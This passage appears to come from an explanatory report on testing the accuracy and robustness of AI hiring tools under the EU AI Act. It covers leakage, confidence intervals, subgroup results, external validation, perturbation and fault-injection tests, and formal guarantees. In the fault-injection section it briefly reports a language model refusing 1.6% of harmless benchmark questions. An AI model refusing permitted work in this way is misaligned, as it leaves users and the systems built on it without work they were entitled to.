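| Selecting features with the test labels | Picking the most informative words in CVs from all the labelled applications | 0.019 for Sharma; for Roth, 0.001 on ordinary data and 0.018 where features were numerous |
| Duplicates | Training on copies of a fifth of the test applications | 0.015 for Sharma |
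| Choosing a version by its test score | Building ten versions and reporting the one that did best on the test | 0.040 for Roth |

The leak in the first row, which textbooks usually warn about, is nearly harmless in these data. The serious leaks use the test labels or reuse the test cases. For example, if a university has two applicants and one is in the test data, about half of the university's encoded value is that test applicant's own label. With fifty applicants, the share falls to a fiftieth. Sharma varied the number of cases per category for one type of model and found that the leak raised AUC by 0.059 with two cases and by 0.006 with fifty, even though the category was pure noise.

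Feature selection can inflate a test result when there are far more features than people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity from each of 59 people. With that many measurements, some will match the diagnoses by chance. Choosing the best matches from all 59 people, including those later used for testing, raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Choosing the most variable measurements, without looking at the diagnoses, had no such effect. A tool that treats every word in a CV as a feature carries a similar risk if the provider has only a few hundred labelled applications.

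The last row of the table shows the team that reran its test until the fifth run gave 86%. Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because some versions are better than others and Roth measured the gain against a version picked at random. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to luck in datasets of about 2,000 cases and about 8% in datasets of 100,000. The 90% figure seems unreliable because it relies on an experiment in which rerunning the same model with ten random starting points and keeping the best result added 0.045. In another experiment in the same paper, that gain was 0.016 for one type of model and zero for another. Either way, the remedy is to choose between versions on separate data and use the test data once.

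### When a purchased model has already seen the test

Suppose the provider builds its tool on a language model bought from another company and tests it on a public collection of labelled CVs. The model's developer may have gathered that collection from the web and trained the model on it. The test would then be contaminated even if the provider split its own data perfectly, and the provider usually can't inspect the model's training data to check.

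Neither of the two leakage studies covers this case, so they don't show how large the effect would be, but their results on duplicates give a hint. In Sharma's tests, copies of test cases raised the AUC by 0.026 for random forests, which can learn individual cases closely, and by 0.007 for logistic regression, which can't. Roth found the same pattern across six types of model. Large language models can memorise a great deal, which suggests a bigger effect, but one CV among billions of documents may have no effect at all.

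The best protection is to test on applications that the developer can't have had, either because they were never public or because people wrote them after the developer finished collecting data. The provider should also check whether its contract lets the developer train on what customers send. If it does, the next version of the model may be trained on any test applications that the provider sends through the developer's online service.

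A provider with only public data can alter the applications by changing names, dates and the order of paragraphs while leaving the qualifications as they were. A large drop in the score suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because a new test can also be harder than the old one. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth attributes the drop to years of reusing the old test, but Recht and colleagues attributed it mostly to slightly harder images. To distinguish memorisation from a harder test, the provider can run both tests on a simple model trained only on the provider's own data. If that model's score drops just as much, the new test is probably harder.

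### How sample size limits a claim

Suppose the test data are clean and contain 400 qualified applicants, of whom the tool shortlists 360. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 400 qualified applicants would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation. If the provider repeated the test many times with new applicants and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

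The Wilson interval, a good choice for proportions, contains every rate r that the observed share p does not contradict. More exactly, it contains every r for which p lies within z standard errors of r:

|p − r| ≤ z × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Here n is the number of qualified applicants tested, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for r gives the two ends of the interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

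For 360 out of 400, the interval runs from 86.7% to 92.6%. The whole interval lies above 85%, so the tool passes. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable when the proportion is close to 0% or 100%. If the tool found 40 out of 40, the simpler formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would start at 91.2%.

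Only qualified applicants count towards n, so testing requires a lot of labelling. To find 400 of them, recruiters would have to label about 2,000 administrator applications or 8,000 tax applications. Using about 200 qualified applicants would reduce the work, but a tool would then have to score about 90% to pass, and one whose true rate is exactly 90% would fall short about half the time. With 400, such a tool would pass about 86% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 470.

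The provider also has to say what "95% confidence" means before it sees the result. If it cares only about the lower limit, it can use a one-sided bound, with z = 1.645, instead of a two-sided one. Both rules are defensible, but a tool that finds 352 of the 400 passes under the one-sided rule, with a lower bound of 85.1%, and fails under the two-sided rule, with a lower bound of 84.4%.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of a rare failure. If the tool's true crash rate is q, the probability that it processes n applications without crashing is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. After 300 applications without a crash, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below about one in a thousand with the same confidence, it needs 3,000 applications without a crash.

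All these formulas assume independent cases. If the 400 qualified applications came from 100 people who each applied four times, they would give the provider less information than 400 independent applications. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of applications per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 applications give about as much information as 160 independent ones. The lower end of the interval is then 84.4%, and the tool fails.

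Some measures, such as AUC, have no equally simple formula for their uncertainty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the most common approach in machine learning. The tester draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. If some people have more than one application in the test set, the tester should draw people at random and include all of each person's applications, rather than draw single applications.

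Providers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single test set. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating until each part has been tested once. The usual confidence interval treats the five scores as independent, although any two of the models share most of their training data. Roth checked such intervals against separate data and found that 95% intervals contained the reference value only 55% of the time. The reference values were also estimates, from samples of about the same size, so even perfect intervals would have contained only around 83% of them. Using the standard deviation of the five scores without dividing it by √5 raised the share from 55% to about 87%.

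### Results for particular groups

Small samples are most of a problem in the group results that the technical documentation must include. Suppose 40 of the 400 qualified applicants have foreign degrees and the tool finds 36 of them. That is 90% again, but the interval now runs from 76.9% to 96.0%, so the provider can't claim that the tool meets the 85% mark for this group, although the result doesn't show that it fails either. If a group has fewer than 22 qualified people, the interval extends below 85% even when the tool finds all of them.

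Groups get smaller quickly as they are defined by more characteristics. Test designers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the share of, for example, women and older people the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that when designers stratify by several characteristics, they tend to preserve the share of each one but not of their combinations. The test data may then contain enough women and enough Black applicants but hardly any Black women. Less obvious characteristics may also need balancing, such as how difficult a case is. In hiring, difficult cases could include people with career breaks or CVs in an unusual format.

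Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a provider checks 20 groups for poor results, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% when the checks are independent. The Holm procedure, which Sharma uses for the five leaks, keeps that chance to at most 5%. It ranks the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect), starting with the smallest. With 20 groups, the first p-value must be at most 0.05/20, the second at most 0.05/19, and so on. The procedure stops at the first result that fails.

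Holm's correction protects the provider from false alarms but makes it easier to miss problems that harm applicants. Suppose the tool finds only 29 of 40 qualified people in one group. If the true rate were 85%, a result that bad would occur about 3% of the time, which is suspicious. Holm's correction would require a probability of at most 0.25%, so the result would not count as significant. For a tool that may discriminate, missing a real problem is worse than investigating a false alarm, so a result that is suspicious before correction should lead the provider to collect more applications from that group and test again.

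A claim that every group passes needs no such correction, because it fails if any one group fails, but it is hard to establish. With ten separate groups of 400 qualified people each, a tool with a true rate of 90% in every group would pass all ten tests only about 22% of the time. Providers therefore have an incentive to test few groups or to report only those that passed. Naming the groups before the test and reporting all of them removes the second option.

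### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Even a large, clean test measures only how often the tool is right, and two equally accurate versions can be wrong about different people. If two versions are each 86% accurate, each is wrong about 14% of applicants, so they can disagree about anywhere from none of the applicants, if they make the same errors, to 28%, if their errors don't overlap. Disagreement between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. When one version shortlists an applicant and the other rejects them, the outcome depends on which version the provider happened to release.

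Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose two measures of it. The provider first trains many models and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. For each person, the conflict ratio is the share of these models in the minority:

c = min(models that say yes, models that say no) / all models kept

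If 60 of 100 models would shortlist an applicant, the conflict ratio is 0.4. The ratio can't exceed 0.5. The second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in the whole dataset whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ.

How much conflict a provider finds between models' predictions depends heavily on how it varies the models. In an artificial dataset where half of the cases were impossible to predict, 10,000 decision trees with different settings but the same training data missed much of the conflict. Using 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample of those data, came much closer to the true amount. The method therefore takes fairly little compute for small models. With COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, close to the 52% from a full list of more than two million models.

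Those percentages sound worse than they are, because they use a δ of zero, which counts someone as conflicted even if only one model out of 500 differs from the rest. They also depend on how much less accurate than the best model a model can be and still be included. In their main test on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues kept any model within 10 percentage points of the best, which was 77.6% accurate. Few employers would regard a model with 68% accuracy as equally good, and a stricter limit would usually leave less conflict.

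Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers let deployers see the conflict ratio for every person assessed, and that people review the cases with high conflict. They accept that this review goes beyond deployers' current duties. They argue that providers should make the individual ratios available because the Act calls for performance on "specific persons". But the full phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could reasonably report only group results.

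The idea is still useful in practice, since it gives the screening tool another criterion for referring an application to a recruiter. But low conflict doesn't mean that a decision is right, since models trained on the same biased labels can all agree on a wrong one. A provider that builds on a purchased language model usually can't retrain that model hundreds of times, so it can vary only the parts it controls.

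### Do results hold at new sites?

An internal validation uses data from the places where the developer built the system, while an external one uses data from elsewhere. A well-known example of a gap between the two involves Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, and its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

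Part of the gap came from the labels. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Later tests of this first version were mostly disappointing too. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list results between 0.54 and 0.72 from nine hospitals in a 2023 study. They also compare other Epic tools with the company's own figures:

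| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Combined external AUC | External studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

A sixth tool, for deaths in intensive care, scored 0.89 in its only external study, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90. Four of the six tools did worse elsewhere, with drops ranging from slight to severe, and the other two did about as well. Some of the drops reflect differences in the patients studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, and it is harder to rank patients by risk when most of them are seriously ill. In the third, which covered older adults in general, the tool scored 0.82.

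Epic's second sepsis model did much better than its first in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. But each health system had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model would work at a new site without that tuning. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

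AUC also depends on the unit of counting. At Michigan, the new model's AUC was 0.82 per hospital visit, but 0.75 when Wong and colleagues scored each prediction over the following four hours. A supplier's figure can be fairly compared with an outside one only if both use the same unit.

Even the tuned model needed different cut-offs at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases. An employer that copies another employer's cut-off for the screening tool takes the same risk.

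Most published models never undergo such a test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* reviewed 75 studies. Of these, 27 included external validation, and only three included prospective evidence, which comes from data collected as events happened.

A single external test isn't enough either. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites an argument by Youssef and colleagues that validation should be repeated locally wherever a model is used. The spread in results between Epic's sites supports this argument. A large employer could repeat the validation, but a small one could not, because it would need about 2,000 labelled applications to repeat the test with 400 qualified administrators and may not receive that many in several years. The provider can help by keeping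 data from several employers of different kinds out of the training set and publishing the result for each, so that a small employer can at least look for one like itself.

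## Testing robustness to errors, faults and changed conditions

A tool that does well at every new employer can still fail on a badly scanned CV, or when a server goes down halfway through a batch. Article 15(4) requires resilience to such errors and faults, and providers test for it by causing them on purpose. Because these tests imitate accidents, a good result is only weak evidence of security. Someone who searches for the worst possible input can do more harm than an accidental error of the same size.

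### What a robustness claim has to state

"The tool is robust to formatting" leaves too much open to pass or fail a test. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of one thing while something else changes within a certain range. They add a tolerance, because few applications need perfect stability. A testable claim about the screening tool would therefore have four parts:

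- what must stay the same: the decision to shortlist or reject
- what may change: the layout of the CV
- how large the change may be: any of twelve common templates, as a PDF or Word file, with identical wording
- how much loss the provider tolerates: a different decision for at most 5% of applications

Changing any part of a robustness claim gives a different claim. For example, the screening tool's decision might stay the same while the score moves by 15 points, which matters if recruiters read the shortlist in order of score. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that the claim must identify what is being assessed, which may be a model or a whole system. The screening tool's model could handle clean text from all twelve templates while the software that extracts the text scrambles every CV with two columns. A claim about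 the model alone would then be true, but it wouldn't help applicants whose CVs were scrambled.

Stability is worth little without accuracy, since a program that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable. Some changes to the input should also change the output. If a scan loses the page with an applicant's professional licence, an unchanged score would be suspicious. The provider therefore has to write down the behaviour it expects for each kind of change before it runs the test.

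### Damaging the inputs step by step

Testers start with a list of disturbances. The draft of Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) describes two ways to compile one. Working top-down, the provider breaks the system's intended purpose into conditions, such as file types, scanner quality and applicants' languages. Working bottom-up, the provider collects failures already seen in the field. A new product has few recorded failures, so its first list will probably miss some disturbances that customers later report.

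Next, testers copy the test set and damage each copy more than the last. Suppose they take the 400 qualified applicants from the clean test and garble random characters, as a poor scan would:

| Characters garbled | Qualified applicants shortlisted | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 360 | 90% |
| 1% | 356 | 89% |
| 5% | 340 | 85% |
| 10% | 296 | 74% |

The result at 1% still meets the 85% mark with 95% confidence, but the interval at 5% extends below the mark. A provider that tested only at 1% would have missed the steep fall at higher severities. To know whether that fall matters, the provider has to check how garbled real scans are. It should stop raising the severity once recruiters can't read the file either, because the tool should refer those applications to a person.

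Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a limit set in advance. If the drop is the only test, a better system can fail while a worse one passes. With a limit of five points, a tool that falls from 90% on clean files to 86% on damaged ones passes, and one that falls from 97% to 91% fails, although the second scores higher on both. Setting a minimum score on the damaged files avoids this.

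A small drop in accuracy can also hide many changed decisions. If damage makes the tool wrong about 20 people it had been right about and, by luck, right about 20 it had been wrong about, its accuracy stays the same. Carvalho and Buhmann (2025) argue more generally in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that using accuracy to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification, and they propose a measure called posterior agreement, based on a theory of model validation. Counting the changed decisions is a simpler remedy for this problem.

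The draft also requires testing each disturbance separately, where possible, and testing "meaningful combinations". Ten disturbances at four levels of severity need 40 runs. Testing every pair at all levels would take another 720, so the provider has to pick pairs that occur together, such as a blurred scan of a CV in the applicant's second language. Running a model on different hardware or at lower numerical precision can also affect robustness. If the company compresses its language model to save money, it should repeat the tests on the compressed version.

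### Tests on other populations and settings

A provider can also test the system on undamaged inputs from a different setting. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thai clinics, it couldn't grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light.

The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes unusual conditions within the intended use from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within the intended use, while Austrian German is outside it. The provider can test on Austrian speakers without committing to serve them, and the results show those users what to expect if they try the system. Similarly, the software company could test its office-jobs tool on warehouse applicants, a misuse it can foresee.

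When only the mix of people changes, the provider can estimate the effect without new data. Suppose the tool finds 92% of qualified applicants with domestic degrees and 80% of those with foreign degrees. Its overall sensitivity falls below 85% once more than 58% of qualified applicants have foreign degrees. This assumes the two rates stay the same at the new employer.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret when the test population differs from the training population. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuberculosis classifier trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on other Shenzhen X-rays and on a US collection. The US images also included other lung abnormalities. A lower score on the US images could come from differences in the patients, the equipment or what the labels cover.

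Paired data remove that doubt where testers can get them. The ISO/IEC draft uses the term "minimal pair" for the same case under normal and abnormal conditions, with nothing else changed. A clinic can photograph the same eye in good and bad light, and the software company can test the same CV as a Word file and as a scan. But testers can't produce the same applicant with a different upbringing, so results from new populations will always reflect several causes at once.

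### Changes that should make no difference

Metamorphic testing does not require labelled applications, which are expensive to produce. The tester changes an application in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then compares the system's outputs before and after. In the simplest version, the change should not affect the right answer, so the output should stay the same.

Suppose the provider puts 1,000 applications into a different template and the tool changes its decision on 40 of them. The flip rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 5.4%, so the provider can't yet claim to meet its 5% limit. The test also gives a minimum error rate, even though no recruiter has labelled the applications. Each applicant is either qualified or not, so when the two decisions differ, one of them must be wrong. That makes at least 40 errors in 2,000 decisions, or an average error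 rate of at least 2% on these files. A low flip rate doesn't show that the tool is accurate, because it can make the same mistake on both versions of an application.

The direction of the flips also matters. If the tool originally shortlisted 300 of the 1,000 applicants and all 40 flips were from shortlist to rejection, then 13% of the shortlisted applicants lost their place because of the new template, an effect that the overall flip rate of 4% understates.

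Other metamorphic tests check whether the output moves in the expected direction. One example in the ISO/IEC draft is a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Adding a cheerful sentence shouldn't make the system noticeably less confident that the text is positive. For the screening tool, adding a required qualification shouldn't lower the score.

The main weakness of this test is that it assumes the changes are harmless. The draft suggests imitating typos by swapping neighbouring characters. This is harmless in most words, but in a date it can turn 2012 into 2021 and make an applicant appear to have nine fewer years of experience. Recruiters should therefore check a sample of the altered applications, unless the software can guarantee that the content is the same.

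### Asking the same question again

Tools built on language models may give different answers to the same input, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. If an applicant has a 90% chance of making the shortlist on any one run, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The provider should rerun the original 1,000 applications unchanged. If 15 decisions flip, the new template probably accounts for only about 25 of the 40 flips seen with it.

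Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of inconsistency in 18 recent models. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. For a question with c correct answers out of six, they calculated:

- accuracy on a single try: c/6
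- the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct: C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n

A question with five correct answers scores 83% on the first measure and 33% on the second. Multiplying the four variants' scores on the second measure gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16 for the family.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% for all 16 answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

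Some of that widening is expected because a model has more chances to fail in 16 tries than in one. If Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, 97.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers out of 16 only about 70% of the time. Its actual figure is much higher because its errors cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right on some tries. Rerunning a question can reveal only the second kind of problem.

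A model can also fail on one variant of a task but succeed on close variants. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants. A provider that tests only one wording of a task could therefore easily miss the wording on which the model fails.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which matter less for a tool that reads text than for one that reads scans. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested whether they would get 16 out of 16.

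Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fully consistent on 80.5% of families at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort, while its chance of being right at least once hardly changed. A provider that lowers the effort setting to save money could therefore reduce consistency without noticing it in an ordinary capability test. Turning off random word selection makes repeated answers to the same input more alike, but it doesn't make answers to two CVs that differ only in layout more alike.

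### Breaking parts of the system on purpose

The screening tool also depends on file storage, text extraction, a database of job descriptions and perhaps another company's model. In fault injection, testers make these parts fail in a controlled copy of the system and check what happens to the applications. The provider decides in advance which responses are acceptable:

| Fault | Acceptable response |
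| --- | --- |
| Text extraction returns an empty page | Give no score and send the file to a recruiter |
| The language model times out or refuses to answer | Try again, then send the file to a recruiter |
| The server restarts during a batch | Resume without losing any application or scoring it twice |
| The database supplies the wrong job description | Notice the mismatch and stop the batch |

The last fault is the most dangerous because it wouldn't crash the tool. The tool would compare accountants with a description of a nursing job and give them all plausible low scores. Refusals also occur in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of Kelly and colleagues' runs, although the questions were harmless.

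Buscemi and colleagues class fault injection as a test and human fallback as a control. For the control, an assessor checks that the system includes a way to hand over to a person. This check seems too weak, since the handover may never trigger, or may send files to a mailbox that nobody reads. Fault injection can test the handover itself, up to the point where a recruiter opens the file.

A fault detector can miss faults and raise false alarms. Suppose a hiring system receives 10,000 applications, 100 of which it can't read. The detector catches 95 of these but also flags 5% of the readable ones, which is 495 applications. Recruiters then receive 590 files, 84% of which didn't need their attention, and may start approving them without looking. The other five unreadable applications still get a score. The figure of five assumes that the detector works normally while text extraction is failing.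 If one outage disables both, all 100 get a score, so testers should also make both fail at the same time.

### Simulating a feedback loop

A feedback loop takes months to develop in use, so a test before release has to simulate it. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that estimates loan applicants' risk of default. The model treats groups fairly at first, but after a few months better-off applicants have learned to game it and marginalised groups pay higher interest.

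To test a screening tool that keeps learning, the provider can let one version select applicants, train the next version on the resulting records, and repeat. Suppose the first version finds 80% of qualified career-changers and 90% of other qualified applicants, and everyone it rejects is recorded as unqualified. If each new version finds the same share of the people recorded as qualified in its training data, the third version finds only 51% of the career-changers who are actually qualified and 73% of the others, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 22.

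Every version still finds 80% of career-changers when measured against its own records, so a test on recent data alone would show no problem. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to assess each update of a continuously learning network on both the new and the previous data. A fixed set of applications with trustworthy labels would expose the decline. The provider can also use the simulation to test a remedy. If recruiters review a random tenth of the rejected applications, and each reviewed case counts ten times in training, the records will again contain about the right share of qualified people.

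The effects of real retraining won't compound this regularly, and a simulation can include only the reactions its designers thought of. It can show that a feedback loop is possible and that a safeguard works against it, but only monitoring the system in use can show whether applicants and employers behave as the designers assumed.

### Proofs instead of trials

All the tests so far are trials, which sample some of the possible changes. A formal proof covers every change within stated limits. Consider a toy scoring rule with two inputs, a and b:

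score = 2a − b + 0.5

The tool shortlists anyone who scores above zero. At a = b = 1 the score is 1.5. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.2. This is still above zero, so the decision can't flip and no further testing of this case is necessary. In general, the lowest score is 1.5 − 3e, where e is the largest change allowed to each input, so the decision is guaranteed only when e is below 0.5.

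Random trials can miss a failure that a proof would find. If each input can change by up to 0.55, some combinations of changes push the score below zero and flip the result, but only about one in 215 combinations does this. A tester who tried 100 random combinations would see no flip about 63% of the time.

Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to do this for neural networks. The tester writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement precisely and runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A typical requirement is that the network still classifies a picture of a car as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. Proving this gives a local guarantee, which covers only that picture. A global guarantee covers all possible inputs. For example, in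 the toy rule, raising *a* never lowers the score, whatever the applicant's other details.

Inconclusive results are common because fast methods use rough bounds. Suppose a network calculates a − a, with a between 0.9 and 1.1. The answer is always zero, but a method that tracks only the range of each term gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors add up until the bounds are useless. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of network unit is either on or off, so 30 units that could be in either state give about a billion combinations. ISO/IEC say that formal methods apply to all types of neural network but can have problems with scale. For language models with billions of parameters, the bounds are usually too loose or the search too long to be useful in practice.

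CVs pose a further problem, because a word cannot change by "up to 0.1". If a CV has 400 words with five acceptable synonyms each, the provider can test all 2,000 single-word replacements, which amounts to a proof for that CV against such changes. But there are about two million ways to replace two words. It is more realistic to use formal methods to prove properties of small parts of the tool, for example that the final scoring formula never penalises extra relevant experience.

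### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without opening up the model. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and lets the model's answers vote. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, and p is above one half, the vote can't change as long as the input moves by less than

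R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. This version is for two possible answers. With more, the formula that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is the share for the winner and p₂ the share for the runner-up.

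The two-answer formula follows from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The winner's share of the vote falls fastest if all the copies with the other answer lie beyond a flat boundary ahead, perpendicular to the direction of movement. In that case the share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. The winner's share reaches 50% when d equals R.

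The toy rule has such a flat boundary. With σ = 0.5, about 91% of the noisy copies of a = b = 1 score above zero, so R = 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.67. This equals the straight-line distance from the point to the nearest one with a score of zero. Changing both inputs by 0.5, as before, moves the point by 0.71, slightly more than R, so the two results agree. If the boundary is curved, the real safe distance may be larger than R.

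The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the rule of three puts p at 99.7% or more, and R is at least 2.75σ. If all of 100,000 copies agree, that lower bound is about 4σ, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by less than 50%. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but makes the model less accurate.

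Screening 10,000 applications this way, with 1,000 noisy copies of each, takes ten million runs of the language model. The guarantee also covers only the vote among noisy copies, so it doesn't apply if a provider tests with smoothing and then sells the plain model. Text adds a further difficulty because numerical noise can't be added directly to words. The provider can add it to the model's internal representation of the text, but a given distance there corresponds to no particular edit that a recruiter would recognise. Alternatively, the provider can delete or replace words at random, which requires a different formula.

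### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers

The main international documents on these methods are the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European edition of Part 1.

| Part | Status | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Technical report from 2021, adopted in Europe in December 2023 | An overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods (the last include field trials and benchmarks), with an annex on disturbing data |
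| 2 | International standard from 2023 | Formal methods, and the properties they can prove |
| 3 | Draft dated December 2025 | Statistical methods, from performance drops and failure rates to estimates of rare failures |

Part 2 deals with four properties. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much the output varies. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, and concerns whether a series of actions can end in a certain state, such as a collision.

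Part 3 is the most useful for the screening tool because flip rates and performance drops are statistical measures. The provider must set limits beforehand for performance drops, failure rates and the estimated probability of a rare failure, and justify them in light of the task, the setting and good practice. The draft gives a procedure for setting these limits but no numerical values. Two more mathematical measures in the draft are suitable only for comparing models. The draft covers only neural networks, which leaves out hand-written scoring rules and decision trees.

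ISO/IEC still list Part 3 as under development, with voting on the draft closed. According to DIN, work on a separate European standard for robustness began only in August 2026, as did work on the one for accuracy. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a practical guide that isn't legally binding.

### Is the duty too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 gives providers no concrete direction because it lacks measures and limits. They divide the missing information into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and say the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They think general standards can't supply these answers either. They find Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 highly generic and doubt that Part 3 will be detailed enough.

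The importance of context has been illustrated by comparing the tuberculosis classifier with one that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. Both use similar networks to find disease in images, but researchers tested the first on patients from another country and the second against six types of deliberate attack. The comparison shows how freely researchers choose their tests, but it doesn't show that each system needed only one kind. Kidney cancer patients also vary, and someone could manipulate an X-ray. Article 15 requires providers to deal with both accidents and attacks. Context can justify varying the severity and limits of the tests, but it is a poor reason to leave out a whole category.

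Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. General standards would set the principles and vocabulary. Standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, with their causes and remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes (test environments that authorities supervise). Providers could add new methods and their own experience to the repository.

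The list of disturbances is the most practical of these ideas. Hiring tools all face much the same file formats and scanning errors, and a shared list would stop each provider from testing only the ones its product handles well. The repository would be easier to keep up to date than a standard, but it needs dated versions, because the recommended test could otherwise change soon after a provider passed it. The repository also relies on companies to describe their failures where competitors can read them.

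Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for auditing robustness. For example, an audit should define the claim, the boundaries of the system and the types of disturbance, and give reasons for any exclusions. It should also check whether a gain in robustness has made accuracy, fairness or privacy worse. In a survey of 128 practitioners, 81% of all ratings supported the requirements. Comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement, that auditors state how limited access to models and services from outside suppliers restricts their conclusion. This would apply to any screening tool built on a purchased language model.

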